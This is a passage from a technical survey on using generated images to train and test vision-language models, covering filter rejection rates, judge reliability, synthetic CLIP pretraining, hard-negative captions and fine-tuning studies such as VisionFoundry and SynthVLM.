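These rates did not predict how useful the images were. The reviewer rejected 5 of 317 images (1.6%) made with basic prompts and 19 of 539 (3.5%) made with more detailed prompts. Yet classifiers trained on three batches from the detailed prompts plus 104 real photographs reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) of 0.700, compared with 0.640 for three batches from the basic prompts. Two batches from the same detailed prompts had three and four rejections but gave F1 scores of 0.728 and 0.636.

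Wang and Wang got their best result by selecting further from the 832 accepted images. They ranked the images by how close each was to the average real photograph of its class, using features from a pretrained network, and trained on the closest 312. F1 rose from 0.615 with the real photographs alone to 0.739, compared with 0.771 from training on all 1,072 available real photographs. Counting the 520 images discarded in this selection as rejections raises the pipeline's rejection rate from 3% to 64% of requests.

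The gain may be smaller than it looks because the baseline of 0.615 is probably a little low. A classifier trained on only 48 real photographs scored 0.653, better than the one trained on 104, and the test set had 308 images.

The 2.8% rejection rate can reflect a good generator, an easy task (the generator had two photographs to copy from) or a lenient reviewer. No one checked the accepted images a second time. If the reviewer missed nine out of ten bad images and never rejected a good one, the generator's error rate would be 28%.

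A video pipeline is near the other extreme. *DesignOrbit* (Tsai, Davis and Hariharan, 2026) trains a model to turn one picture of a building into a video that circles it. The verifier reconstructs the camera's position in each frame. A clip passes only if all 81 frames fit into one consistent scene and the camera covers at least 351° of the circle at a steady distance and in a steady direction.

| | First round | Second round |
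|---|---|---|
| Clips generated | about 2,160 | about 3,125 |
| All frames placed | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| All checks passed | 13.9% | 9.6% |

In the first round, the frame check alone rejected 26% of the clips, and the full set of checks rejected 86%.

Many of the clips that failed in the first round may actually show the full circle. Tsai and colleagues rendered those buildings from 3D models along a closed circular path, and a second model filled in only the surroundings. When the program found an incomplete circle, the invented surroundings had presumably caused errors in the reconstruction. Strict filtering still helped. A model trained on first-round clips that had passed only the frame check never completed a circle in testing, while one trained on clips that had passed every check did so 11.7% of the time.

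### Acceptance by kind of request

A generator's acceptance rate depends heavily on what people ask it to draw. The clearest evidence comes from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini to make test images, many deliberately odd, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Two people labelled each image without knowing the intended answer. The study kept an image only if both chose that answer and approved the image's quality.

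| What the image had to show | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 88.9% |
| Direction in which an object faces | 50.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 38.5% (80 of 208) |
| Number of an animal's legs | 36.4% (110 of 302) |

With these rates, a dataset with nine colour questions for every leg-counting question would have a rejection rate of 16%. With the proportions reversed, the same generator and reviewers would produce a rate of 58%. Some images were rejected for ambiguity or poor quality, and requiring both reviewers to approve each image adds more rejections. If each reviewer independently rejected 10% of good images, together they would reject 19%.

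GenEval, which uses an object-detection model to check images (*Normalizing Trajectory Models*, 2026), gives comparable figures for many generators. The table shows the percentage of images that passed. The last row comes from *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which introduces that generator, and the others come from *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026).

| Generator | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position |
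|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 74 | 39 | 85 | 15 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81 | 79 | 74 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 89 | 73 | 83 | 34 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 92 | 85 | 92 | 75 |
| Qwen-Image | 92 | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts | 95 | 93 | 92 | 87 |
| Nucleus-Image | 95 | 78 | 92 | 85 |

Position improved most, while colour was already fairly reliable and changed much less. A filter with this judge would have rejected 85% of SDXL's images for position prompts, but only 13% of Qwen-Image's with rewritten prompts. A high rejection rate on spatial prompts in an old study is therefore weak evidence about current generators.

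Rewriting prompts helps with some requests and hurts with others, as the Fine-T2I counts for long written text and people's activities showed earlier. In the same set of images in varied shapes, rewriting raised the number kept for counting prompts by 9% and lowered it for colour prompts by 5%. Both versions started from the same underlying prompts, so the differences arose during image generation or filtering.

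A generator's score on one set of prompts doesn't carry over to others. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana, is the generator in VisionFoundry, where 78% of the audited images were correct. On the broad test in *UniGenBench++* (2025), it scores 87.3 out of 100, compared with 88.4 for FLUX.2 Pro and 92.7 for the newer Nano Banana Pro. It scores only 61.7 in *Everything in Its Place* (2026), which tests spatial requests through questions about each image. Its images were correct on 55.5% of the questions about position, 58.9% about orientation, 31.8% about comparisons and 33.5% about which object hides another.

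Even the same generator's scores on the same test can differ between papers. For the open model Janus-Pro-7B, *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* lists GenEval scores of 79% for counting and 60% for position, while *Nucleus-Image* lists 59% and 79%.

### How reliable are the judges?

An automatic verifier's errors can change from one version to the next. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) describes a program that checks properties such as colour, shape, size and contact between objects. It agreed with a person on 454 of 508 generated images (89.4%). After the developers used the person's labels to adjust it, it agreed on 481 of the same 508 images (94.7%). The higher figure is probably a little optimistic, because the developers measured it on the same labels.

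People disagree with each other too, most of all on counting. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), two people each counted the objects in 1,520 generated pictures. Their first counts matched exactly for 57% of the pictures, with 74% agreement when the prompt asked for 2 to 8 objects and 52% when it asked for 12 to 30. The researchers settled the rest with a third count. An audit with a single reviewer would have recorded some of these miscounts as errors by the generator or the verifier.

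When people and a verifier disagree, it is sometimes unclear which is right. In *Verifier-Guided Synthetic Augmentation for 3D Human Shape Generation* (2026), six people rated 400 generated body shapes without knowing what the verifier had decided. They judged accepted shapes valid 83.4% of the time and rejected shapes valid 53.7% of the time. The verifier may have discarded many good shapes, but the raters agreed only moderately with each other and saw only still pictures, in which some of the faults the verifier flags may be hard to see.

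### What to report with a rejection rate

Readers can compare a rejection rate with another only if the study also gives the following:

- The denominator. VisionFoundry's 40 rejections are 28.6% of its 140 attempts, but they would be 40% if divided by accepted images, as Wang and Wang do. Measured that way, a rate can exceed 100%.
- The number of retries, edits and unused candidates. If each attempt fails 28.6% of the time and the pipeline allows three independent tries, it gives up on only 2.3% of its prompts. Real pipelines would give up on more, because a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again.
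- The judge, including its version, its instructions and every threshold. A study with several checks should give the pass rate for each, as Tsai and colleagues do.
- The prompts, with a separate rate for each kind of request and a note on whether a language model rewrote them.
- An audit of both kept and rejected images, with more than one reviewer for counting and direction.

The audit need not cover every image. If $w_k$ is the share of wrong images in a random sample of the kept ones and $w_r$ the share in a random sample of the rejected ones, the generator's error rate is

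$$e=(1-r)\,w_k+r\,w_r.$$

For VisionFoundry this gives $0.714\times1\%+0.286\times75\%=22.1\%$, as before. The sample of kept images should be the larger one because false accepts are rare. At VisionFoundry's rate, a reviewer would have to check about 1,000 kept images to find ten false accepts.

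## Pretraining vision-language models on generated images

A generated image that passes its checks becomes half of a training pair, and CLIP's loss treats every pair as correct. For a batch of $N$ images $x_i$ with captions $y_i$, one half of the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{x\to y}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s(x_i,y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s(x_i,y_k)/\tau)}.$$

$s$ is the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a caption's vector. The temperature $\tau$ is a small number, about 0.01 in a trained CLIP model, that magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption among the $N$ in the batch. The other half of the loss uses the probability the model gives to the right image for each caption, among the $N$ images.

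The training formula stays the same when the images are generated, but the image-caption pairs contain different errors. On the web, the photograph usually comes first, and its text may describe something else. In a generated pair, the caption comes first, as the prompt, so the image usually shows the main subject but may lack smaller details. If a language model writes the captions too, its tendencies also determine which subjects the dataset covers.

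### Thirty million generated pairs

In *SynthCLIP*, Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models only on generated images and captions. They started with about 500,000 concepts from Wikipedia and WordNet, and Mistral 7B wrote captions of at most 15 words, each about one concept. A caption can also mention other concepts, such as a tree in a caption about a bird. The researchers therefore counted how often each concept occurred and thinned out captions containing the frequent ones, as PolyGen later did. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated one image per caption at guidance scale 2.

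For comparison, they trained the same network on two sets of captioned web photographs, CC3M (3 million pairs) and the 8.8 million pairs of CC12M that were still online. The tests are the same kinds as in the PolyGen table, and all scores are percentages.

| Training pairs | Linear probing | Few-shot | Image retrieval | Text retrieval | Zero-shot ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million real | 63.3 | 74.2 | 33.7 | 42.9 | 14.9 |
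| 3 million generated | 63.7 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 46.0 | 9.5 |
| 8.8 million real | 76.7 | 84.9 | 58.9 | 71.7 | 33.6 |
| 20 million generated | 74.6 | 83.4 | 59.0 | 75.7 | 28.0 |
| 30 million generated | 75.0 | 84.9 | 61.7 | 77.1 | 30.5 |

Pretraining on 30 million generated image-text pairs gave about the same aggregate performance (0.2% higher) as pretraining on 8.8 million real pairs, or about 3.4 generated pairs for each real one. The results matched only on average, because better retrieval made up for worse ImageNet accuracy. With 8.8 million pairs of each kind, aggregate performance was 15% lower with the generated pairs.

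At 3 million pairs, nearly all of the gap between synthetic and real data was on ImageNet, and much of it came from the captions' subjects. When Hammoud and colleagues generated captions only for the 40,000 concepts that occur in CC3M, ImageNet accuracy rose from 9.5% to 12.6%, whereas 40,000 random concepts gave 9.2%. The choice of concepts therefore accounts for more than half of the 5.4-point gap to real data, but making that choice required a real dataset.

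The choice of language model for writing the prompts also mattered. Text retrieval fell from 46.0% to 36.5% when Vicuna 33B wrote them instead of Mistral 7B, although Vicuna is the larger model. Replacing the prompts with new captions, which LLaVA wrote from the finished images, raised image retrieval by 9.6 points. In one case the prompt mentioned a bench that the generator had left out, and the new caption omitted it. Hammoud and colleagues also found that new captions for real images helped more than new images for real captions.

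Generated pairs worked better for rare subjects. On ten categories never named in CC12M's captions, the model trained on 8.8 million generated pairs was 60.0% accurate, compared with 44.2% for the one trained on CC12M. Generated pairs were also useful for pretraining before CC12M. After five further passes over CC12M, the model trained on 30 million generated pairs reached 37.9% on ImageNet, compared with 33.6% for training on CC12M alone.

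### How accuracy grows with more images

The number of generated images that replace one real image depends on the size of the dataset and on the test. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, measured this over a much wider range. They fitted the test loss $L$ to the number of training images $D$ with

$$L(D)\propto D^{-k}.$$

A larger $k$ means that extra images help more. With $k=0.2$, doubling the dataset cuts the loss by 13%, and with $k=0.1$ by 7%.

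To train classifiers, they generated versions of ImageNet with Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and Google's Muse, in 54 combinations of generator, guidance scale and prompt style. The formula held from 125,000 to about 4 million images. Beyond that the curve flattened, and a larger network delayed this but did not prevent it. Better prompts and lower guidance raised $k$ considerably, but training on real photographs still scaled much better.

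Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues later tested some of these classifiers in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024). When the image prompts combined the class name with a caption, a classifier trained on 1 million generated images reached 50% accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, and one trained on 16 million reached 60%. The same type of network reached 77% after training on 1.2 million real photographs, though with a different training recipe.

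Training on generated images worked better when the test images were unlike ImageNet. On sketches and on a collection of cartoons and other artistic renditions, models trained on large generated sets could beat models trained on the real ImageNet training set. ImageNet is a fairly weak baseline for these tests, because it contains few such pictures and the generators had been trained on many.

Fan and colleagues then fitted $k$ separately for each of the 1,000 classes. They also generated 50 images per class and checked how reliably a strong ImageNet classifier recognised them. Classes that it recognised well tended to have a higher $k$. Variety within a class had little relation to $k$, perhaps because 50 images are too few to measure it. For some classes, generated images scaled better than real ones. In the classes that Fan and colleagues call "Poor", accuracy began low and barely improved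 with more data, because Stable Diffusion didn't draw the right thing.

The CLIP experiments used captions from LAION-400M, a set of web image-text pairs, and Stable Diffusion generated an image for each caption at guidance scale 1.5. In the combined runs, every caption had both a real and a generated image, and one of the two was chosen at random at each training step. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent, averaged over 15 classification datasets.

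| Captions | Generated images | Real images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| 4 million | 21.0 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| 16 million | 33.9 | 49.8 | 51.9 |
| 128 million | 42.9 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| 371 million | 48.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 |

By this measure, a model trained on 371 million generated images performed slightly worse than one trained on 16 million real images, a ratio of more than 20 to 1, compared with 3.4 to 1 for SynthCLIP. On ImageNet alone, it matched a model trained on 64 million real images, a ratio of about 6 to 1. The prompts probably explain some of the difference between the two studies, since Fan and colleagues used raw web captions and SynthCLIP used short, clear sentences.

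The gap between training on generated and real images also depends on the test. With 371 million captions, the model trained on generated images scored 95.7% on STL-10, and the one trained on real images scored 97.0%. On CIFAR-10, they scored 51.9% and 93.9%. The two tests share nine of their ten categories, but CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged. The model trained on generated images had evidently learned to recognize objects such as trucks but failed when the picture quality was poor.

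Adding generated images to real ones helped a lot when captions were scarce. With the full 371 million captions, it did better than real images alone on only six of the 15 datasets.

### What later work changed

Both studies used older generators, from 2022 and 2023. Adamkiewicz and colleagues have since shown that newer generators can be worse sources of training images when the prompt is only a class name. Bartkowiak and colleagues have shown that much of this loss comes from guidance. Neither result transfers directly to CLIP, where each image usually has its own caption. The repetitiveness of newer generators should matter less there, and the closer match between their images and the prompt should matter more. A repeat of SynthCLIP with a 2026 generator might well need fewer than 3.4 generated pairs for each real one, but this is a guess.

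No one appears to have published such a repeat. Fan and colleagues' set of 371 million generated images still seems to be the largest used to train a CLIP model, and searches for larger runs from 2025 and 2026 found none. PolyGen added newer generators but trained each model on only 500,000 images.

At the scale of billions of images, developers generate captions instead of images. According to *MobileCLIP2* (2025), its predecessor MobileCLIP used five generated captions for each image, and most of the benefit came from the first one or two. This agrees with Hammoud and colleagues' comparison of new captions with new images.

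*GMAIL* (2026) changes the training rather than the images, treating generated images as a modality separate from photographs, just as text is. It first trains a model on generated images alone, using a loss that aligns their embeddings with those of real images, and then uses that model to help train other vision-language models. The reported gains increase with the amount of generated data and include better captions from LLaVA.

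### Where these models are more and less robust

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles blur, odd settings or deliberate manipulation. Singh and colleagues tested this kind of robustness in several types of model, including the CLIP models of Fan and colleagues. The figures below are for the three versions trained on 371 million captions, which differ only in their training images.

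| Test | Real | Generated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | 66% | 55% | 66% |
| Share of accuracy kept with noise, blur or compression | 52% | 31% | 52% |
| Share kept after a tiny deliberate change to the pixels | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Share kept for objects in unusual circumstances | 61% | 54% | 61% |
| Points lost when the background suggests another class (lower is better) | 7.2 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
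| Reliance on shape over texture | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

In the last row, a model with a small gap is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

Models trained only on generated images do worst on images with everyday damage such as noise, blur and compression. Singh and colleagues explain that real photographs contain this damage but it is missing from the clean generated images used for training. This explanation also fits the collapse on CIFAR-10. Mixing in real images removed the weakness completely.

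Greater reliance on shape is usually a good sign, because people also recognise objects mainly by shape, but here it may result from a weakness in the training images. Singh and colleagues suggest that generated images lack variety in texture, which leaves the model little but shape to learn from. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found texture to be the weak point of generated images.

Classifiers trained on generated images did worse than CLIP models in several respects. One trained on 16 million generated images kept 17% of its accuracy after deliberate pixel changes, while its counterpart trained on real images kept 36%. CLIP's results are mixed on recognising images that belong to no known category. The CLIP model trained on generated images had a lower false alarm rate than OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on real images (76% against 79%), but scored lower on separating images in known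 categories from the rest (0.72 against 0.76).

### Captions that differ in one detail

A CLIP model can do well in ordinary training while ignoring word order. Suppose an image of a dumpster in front of a candle has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.05 with a caption about a beach. At a temperature of $\tau=0.01$, the beach caption has a weight of $e^{-25}$ relative to the right one, so it contributes almost nothing to the loss. A caption that puts the candle in front of the dumpster might have similarity 0.29 and a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. The model then has to learn to tell the two captions apart, but random batches almost never contain such a caption.

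These near misses are the hard negatives that PolyGen also trains on. In *TripletCLIP*, Patel, Kusumba and colleagues (2024) used Mistral 7B to change a few details in the caption of each real image in CC3M and CC12M, for example turning a red helmet blue, and SDXL-Turbo to generate an image matching the new caption. This produced about 13 million extra pairs. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on CC3M with different parts of this data, each for the same number of steps.

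| Hard negatives added | SugarCrepe (%) | Retrieval (%) | Zero-shot ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Images only | 56.3 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Captions only | 61.7 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| Both | 63.5 | 16.4 | 7.3 |

Most of the gain on SugarCrepe, the test of fine distinctions, comes from the captions, which cost far less to produce than images. The images add 1.8 points, or 1.5 in the larger runs on CC12M. The images matter more for retrieval and ImageNet, probably because each altered image and its caption also serve as an additional correct pair.

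The doubling on ImageNet may be partly due to a weak baseline. An ordinary CLIP model of the same size reached 8.0% in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026), using 1.7 million CC3M pairs and batches four times as large.

### When the image misses the detail

An appendix to *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data* gives an example of a synthetic image that doesn't match its caption. The real caption describes a pizza on a pan next to a paper cut-out, and the altered caption swaps the pizza and the cut-out. An image-editing method was supposed to edit the original image to match the altered caption, but the new image still shows the pizza on the pan.

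Training on this pair pulls the picture towards the wrong caption and away from the right one. If the model gives both captions the same similarity, the loss from this comparison is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If it gives the right caption 0.30 and the wrong one 0.29, the loss is $\ln(1+e)\approx1.31$. Training therefore penalises the model for distinguishing the detail that the pair was meant to teach. A missing bench does much less harm with an ordinary caption, because no other caption in the batch differs from it only in that detail.

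Such failures are probably common, since Qwen usually could not name the intended change in PolyGen's image pairs.

Patel and colleagues limit the harm by leaving out some comparisons. With $x'$ and $y'$ for the altered images and captions, their loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{y\to x}+\mathcal L_{x\to\{y,y'\}}+\mathcal L_{y'\to x'}+\mathcal L_{x'\to\{y',y\}}.$$

The loss contrasts each image with both sets of captions, but each caption only with images from its own set. This omits the comparison in which an original caption must be matched to its photograph rather than to the altered image, which may still show what that caption describes. That is why Brusini and colleagues adopted this loss for PolyGen. It solves only part of the problem, because the last term still pulls a faulty image towards its altered caption and away from the original one.

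Filtering helps too. When Patel and colleagues kept the 1.4 million CC12M examples with the highest CLIPScore, averaged over the original and altered pairs, SugarCrepe accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 63.5% for the unfiltered 2.6 million examples from CC3M. CC12M is larger and more varied than CC3M, so filtering may not explain the whole gain.

Because the original images are photographs and the altered ones are generated, a model trained this way can also learn a shortcut, matching anything with the generator's texture to an altered caption. On 50,000 examples of Patel and colleagues' own altered data, their TripletCLIP model picked the right caption 92% of the time, compared with 53% for ordinary CLIP. They attribute part of this to spurious correlations.

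Li and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data*, also generate images for captions reworded without changing their meaning, so that the model can no longer use a generated look as a shortcut to the answer. Without these extra pairs, accuracy on SugarCrepe++ fell from 66.4% to 58.0%. They also feed features of the real photograph into the generator to keep framing and background similar, then match the result to the photograph's style.

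They fine-tuned an existing CLIP model on COCO photographs plus the generated data and averaged its accuracy over four tests of fine distinctions.

| Added to the real images and captions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.3 |
| Generated images | 69.8 |
| Generated captions | 74.0 |
| Both | 74.5 |
| Both, with images kept close to the photographs | 75.6 |
| The same, with an adaptive margin loss | 77.4 |

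The adaptive margin loss makes allowance for faulty images. Let $d$ be an image's similarity to a supposedly right caption minus its similarity to a supposedly wrong one. The loss is $\max(0,m-d)$, where the margin $m$ depends on $d$. With the chosen settings, the loss is zero once $d$ reaches 0.005. It is 0.006 at $d=0$ and rises to 0.030 at $d=-0.02$. Below that it drops to zero, on the assumption that when a model favors the supposedly wrong caption this strongly, the model is right and the label is wrong.

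That assumption can fail. If a model reliably confuses left and right, the method would throw away its most useful corrections. The method also keeps an ordinary contrastive loss alongside the margin loss, so the model still learns from the faulty pairs. The adaptive margin raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points over a fixed margin.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues avoid faulty generated images by making hard negatives directly from the vectors in a batch. Their method blends the vectors of two captions that resemble the right one, or adds a little noise to one such vector, and does the same for images. It adds about 9% to training time. Blends that included the right caption made the model worse because the supposed wrong answer was then partly right. With those blends left out and the temperature fixed, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy rose from 10.4% to 11.0%. Their tests cover retrieval and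 classification, so it is still unknown whether blended vectors can teach a model which of two objects is in front.

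## Fine-tuning vision-language models on generated images

Pretraining a CLIP model takes millions of image-text pairs, but fine-tuning an existing assistant can take a few thousand examples. The assistant has already learned what dumpsters and candles look like, mostly from photographs, so the generated images only have to improve its answers to certain kinds of question. For an image $x$, a question $u$ and an answer made up of word pieces $a_1,\dots,a_n$, fine-tuning lowers

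$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(a_j\mid x,u,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}).$$

Each token in the stored answer affects the training update in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 20% therefore has sixteen times the effect of one at 95%. Images that don't match their stored answers also have a large effect. If the stored answer is "the dumpster is closer" but the generator put the candle in front, a model that judges the picture correctly gives the stored answer a low probability, and training pushes it away from the correct judgement.

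### VisionFoundry's results

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on their 10,000 examples, 1,000 for each of ten perception tasks. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MiMo-VL-7B from Xiaomi and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision from Meta. Each model went through the data once in batches of 128, or about 78 updates. The scores below are percentages before and after fine-tuning, each averaged over four runs.

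| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Llama-3.2-11B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, pairs | 35.3 → 42.0 | 42.7 → 46.7 | 43.3 → 57.3 |
| CV-Bench-2D | 67.3 → 72.4 | 70.4 → 71.7 | 74.3 → 79.0 |
| CV-Bench-3D | 66.0 → 76.5 | 74.4 → 75.3 | 72.3 → 83.7 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.0 → 66.9 | 63.0 → 64.6 | 65.9 → 67.5 |
| BLINK | 48.1 → 47.9 | 34.3 → 35.5 | 58.9 → 58.7 |
| MMMU | 48.0 → 47.1 | 40.1 → 40.7 | 49.4 → 52.3 |
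| MMStar | 55.7 → 54.5 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 53.7 → 62.7 |
| MMBench | 75.8 → 76.1 | 66.6 → 73.8 | 50.5 → 81.6 |
| MathVista | 62.3 → 62.9 | 47.0 → 48.3 | 39.1 → 52.4 |
| OCRBench | 82.7 → 82.4 | 75.4 → 75.2 | 83.3 → 82.9 |

The first four rows are the perception tests. MMVP uses pairs of similar images and counts a pair only if the model answers correctly for both. CV-Bench covers counting and position in its 2D part, and depth and distance in its 3D part. RealWorldQA consists of practical questions about real scenes. The other tests cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and reading text.

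All three models improved on every perception test. MMVP has only 150 pairs, so Qwen's 6.7-point gain on it is ten more correct pairs. Qwen changed little on the general tests, and it lost 0.2 to 1.2 points on BLINK, MMMU and MMStar. The BLINK result somewhat weakens the case for VisionFoundry. Zhou and colleagues class BLINK as a general test, but it covers perceptual skills close to those the generated data was meant to teach, such as judging depth and matching points between two views. MiMo did not improve on BLINK either.

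Some of the largest gains probably have little to do with vision. MiMo's score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, rose by 31 points after 78 training updates on questions about colour, depth and direction. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better perception supported its general abilities. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning may mostly have taught MiMo to answer directly in the expected form. MiMo normally reasons at length before answering, but the researchers switched this reasoning off for the tests and put an empty reasoning block before every training answer. Llama's rise from 0.0% to 6.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks a model to locate items in software screenshots, may have a similar explanation.

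### Single tasks, data size and training time

Zhou and colleagues also trained ten copies of Qwen, each on the 1,000 examples of one task. With a batch size of 128, each received only about eight updates, yet all gained between 5.5 and 8.0 points on CV-Bench-3D. The copy trained on colour and appearance gained 7.7 points, more than the 6.4 gained by the copy trained on depth order, one of the skills that CV-Bench-3D tests.

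Most of the 10.5-point gain on CV-Bench-3D therefore did not depend on which skill the images were meant to teach. Practice at giving short, definite answers about a picture may explain part of the gain but is unlikely to explain all of it, because a similar set of 1,000 short questions about photographs, described below, raised the score by only about 2.6 points. On MMVP, by contrast, the single-task copies scored between 34.7% and 38.0% on pairs, against 42.0% for the model trained on all ten tasks, so the MMVP gain seems to need either the variety or the longer training.

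On the general tests BLINK, MathVista and MMStar, the model trained on all 10,000 examples scored below all ten single-task copies. The copies all scored above the original Qwen on BLINK and MathVista. Qwen apparently began to lose general ability between eight and 78 updates.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen on random subsets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples and on the full set of 10,000. The perception scores rose with data size, apart from a few small dips. However, each run made one pass over its data, so the run on the full set also made twenty times as many updates as the run on 500 examples. When Qwen was trained repeatedly on 1,000 examples from one task, its scores kept improving for about eight passes, or roughly 62 updates, which is close to the number in one pass over the full set. These results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from new images and how much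 from longer training.

### Reinforcement learning on the same images

Fine-tuning shows the model the right answer. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce answers and rewards the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues used GRPO, a method in which the model answers each question several times, here four. A small language model compares each answer with the stored one and gives a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. Training then makes answer $i$ more or less likely according to

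$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the four answers. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is nothing to prefer and the question teaches the model almost nothing.

| Model | MMVP pairs, fine-tuning | MMVP pairs, GRPO | CV-Bench-3D, fine-tuning | CV-Bench-3D, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.0 | 46.0 | 76.5 | 72.3 |
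| MiMo-VL-7B | 57.3 | 48.0 | 83.7 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 46.7 | 45.3 | 75.3 | 76.3 |

GRPO improved all three models on every perception test, but on average its gains were no larger than those from fine-tuning. The smaller gains for MiMo are consistent with fine-tuning having taught it an answer format, because the reward model can accept a correct answer in any wording. Zhou and colleagues report GRPO results only for the perception tests, so it isn't clear whether GRPO also reduced the models' general ability.

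### What the control experiments isolate

Zhou and colleagues ran several more experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-3B to test which parts of the pipeline matter. Four of these experiments each changed one component and held the rest fixed.

| What changes | Training data | Difference in score on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered images instead of unfiltered | 1,000 examples, one task | +0.3 to +2.6 |
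| Generated images instead of photographs, with the same captions and questions | Captions of photographs | +0.3 to +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image instead of Qwen-Image-2512 as generator | 1,000 examples, one task | 0 to +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro instead of Qwen2.5-VL-3B as verifier | 1,000 examples, one task | −0.7 to +1.1 |

The single task is always orientation and direction, and the five tests vary between rows. The ten single-task copies differed by 1.0 point on BLINK and 1.3 points on CV-Bench-2D only because they trained on different questions, so differences of less than a point in the table are weak evidence.

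If the audited run's error rate of about 22% also applied here, the unfiltered set contained about 220 wrong images and the filtered set about ten. Filtering raised scores most on MathVista (2.6 points) and BLINK (1.2). Without filtering, Qwen fell below its original score on BLINK, MathVista and OCRBench, so the wrong images did some harm. The comparison leaves out CV-Bench-3D and MMVP, where VisionFoundry's gains were largest.

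**Real versus generated images.** The researchers first compared their generated orientation set with 1,000 photographs from LLaVA's training data. Gemini 3 Pro captioned the photographs, and a language model wrote questions and answers from the captions. Fine-tuning on the generated set gave higher scores on all five tests, by 5.3 points on CV-Bench-3D and by less than a point on the others, but the questions in the two sets also differed.

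A stricter version removed that difference by keeping the captions, questions and answers and generating new images from the captions. Training on these images beat training on the photographs by 2.6 points on CV-Bench-3D, 2.1 on BLINK and less than a point on the other three tests. This isolates the effect of the image source, but under conditions that favour generated images. If a caption gets something wrong about its photograph, the question and answer contain the same mistake. The generated image follows the caption, so it may agree with the answer where the photograph does not. Questions written directly from the photographs might have removed the advantage.

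Another experiment compared training on 2,000 VisionFoundry examples plus 2,000 from LLaVA's data with training on 4,000 from LLaVA's data. The mixture did better on the perception tests and about equally well on the others. But VisionFoundry's questions were targeted and LLaVA's were general, so the improvement could come from the questions, the generated images or both. Training on 2,000 photographs labelled for depth and direction might work just as well.

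Fine-tuning Qwen on images from Qwen-Image-2512, an open model, raised its CV-Bench-3D score by 7.9 points, the same gain as with Google's generator. Gains on the other four tests were between 0.3 and 0.9 points. The images don't have to come from a closed generator, at least for questions about orientation.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B can also filter the images for its own training. This raised its CV-Bench-3D score by 6.8 points, against 7.9 with Gemini 3 Pro as verifier, and gave slightly better results than Gemini's filtering on three of the other four tests. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit does not simply come from using a stronger model as verifier. That seems right, since the answers come from the prompts, not the verifier. But the comparison has no unfiltered set from the same generator, so it doesn't show how much Qwen's own filtering contributed.

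Only this variant, with images from Qwen-Image-2512 and Qwen as verifier, was tested at full size, with 10,000 training examples across all ten tasks. The CV-Bench-3D score rose from 66.0% to 75.2%, and the MMVP pair score rose from 35.3% to 40.7%. CV-Bench-2D reached 69.3%, compared with 72.4% in the main experiment. Either the new generator or the new verifier could be responsible for the lower score.

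### SynthVLM: replacing LLaVA's first training stage

LLaVA's training has two stages. The first uses 558,000 captioned web images to train only the adapter between the vision encoder and the language model. The second trains the adapter and the language model together on 665,000 instruction examples. *SynthVLM* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the first stage's images with 100,000 generated ones and left the second stage unchanged.

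They collected captions from several web datasets and removed advertisements, repetitive text and bad grammar. They then kept the 40% of captions that matched their original images best by CLIPScore, which left a million. Stable Diffusion XL drew one image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels for each caption, and the researchers kept the tenth with the highest values of

$$S=\text{CLIPScore}+0.5\cdot\text{SSIM}.$$

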